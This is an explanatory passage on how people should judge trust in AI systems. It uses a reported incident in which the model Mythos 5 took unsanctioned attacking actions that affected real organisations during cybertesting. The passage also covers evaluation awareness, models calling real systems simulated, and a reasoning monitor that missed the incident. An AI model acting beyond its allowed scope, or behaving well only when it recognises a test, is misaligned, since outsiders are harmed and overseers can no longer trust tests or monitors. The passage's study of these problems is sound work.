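Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. The models pursued what the testers had asked for, but in ways that harmed outsiders. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a lack of integrity than a lack of benevolence towards the user. A user who asked only whether a system was trying to help her would miss this problem.

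Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Tests can measure whether a model recognises harm, but these models often attacked despite recognising it.

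Limited skill can also be a reason for confidence that a partner won't cause serious harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. Their fairly brief review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, which they did not think came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

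Such a reason weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

### When more competence warrants less trust

In a model with only ability and difficulty, a more able partner is always a better choice, but this no longer holds when the partner's aims are in doubt.

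Suppose Nadia is considering whether to let an AI system manage her employer's computer accounts. If its aims are good, it will attempt the useful work, which has difficulty 0 and is worth 10 points. If they are bad, it will attempt something harmful that would cost 2,000 points. The employer's safeguards make this harder, with a difficulty of 4. Nadia is 99% sure that the system's aims are good, so on average letting it manage the accounts is worth

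0.99 × P(useful work succeeds) × 10 − 0.01 × P(harmful act succeeds) × 2,000

The Rasch formula gives both probabilities.

| System's ability | Useful work succeeds | Harmful act succeeds | Average value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | −4.8 |

The system with ability 1 is the best choice of the four. More able systems are only slightly better at the useful work, which is already fairly easy, but much better at getting past the safeguards. With the most able system, Nadia would need to be 99.3% sure of its aims to break even.

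The result depends on the stakes. If the penalty for the harmful act were 20 points instead of 2,000, the most able system would be the best choice, worth 9.7 points.

A system can become more able without becoming less trustworthy. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If better training makes Nadia more confident of a system's aims, she can reasonably trust it with more, even as its ability grows. But she needs good evidence about those aims, which a record of success at its tasks doesn't provide.

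### Good behaviour under test

A system may behave well in a test of its conduct because it has good aims or because it has recognised the test, so its behaviour doesn't prove good aims in the way that solving a new physics problem proves ability.

Suppose Nadia initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system's aims are bad. If they are good, it behaves well in every test. If they are bad, it behaves well in every test it recognises and in 70% of the others. The table shows what she should believe after the system behaves well in all ten tests.

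| Share of tests that a system with bad aims would recognise | Chance that this system's aims are bad |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Half | 2.1% |
| Nine in ten | 7.6% |
| All | 10% |

If the system would recognise every test, she learns nothing from the ten good results. She would learn more from how it behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, or from evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as examining its internal workings.

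Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The two explanations imply very different behaviour in real use.

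A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse, since it may conclude that nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have taken those actions on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also described real systems as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

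A model's statements about its beliefs are also weak evidence. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

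### What a model of trust would need

A fuller model would need the partner's aims, the stakes and the judge's ability to detect errors, as well as competence. One simple version says that Nadia should rely on a system if

r × p × b > (1 − k) × (r × (1 − p) × l + (1 − r) × q × h)

On the left, r is the chance that the system's aims are good, p is its chance of success if they are, and b is what she gains from a success. On the right, l is the cost of an honest mistake, q is the chance that a system with bad aims does harm, h is the cost of that harm, and k is the chance that she catches a problem in time to prevent the loss. Most competence models estimate only p.

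The formula treats k as a fixed number, but k may fall as systems become more capable. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The same monitor caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour. Nadia may likewise spot a clumsy error more easily than a well-argued one.

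Researchers have fitted or analysed models that include some of what competence judgements leave out. Mayer and Davis related employees' trust in their human managers to ability, benevolence and integrity. Shafto and colleagues' model of children's choices includes knowledge and helpfulness but not stakes. Huang and colleagues' model of workers who use AI includes stakes and checking but not the system's aims. Nobody appears to have fitted a model with all of these variables to people's judgements of AI partners.

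Doubts about a system's skill and doubts about its aims can lead to the same behaviour. If Nadia ignores a system's advice, she may think it is wrong or think it is misleading her. An experimenter could separate the two by telling participants that the system's owner earns money from their mistakes on some questions and from their correct answers on others. Doubts about skill should make participants rely less on the advice for both kinds of question, while doubts about aims should do so mainly where the owner profits from mistakes. Repeating the experiment with different stakes, and with and without a chance to check the answers, would show how much each of these factors matters.
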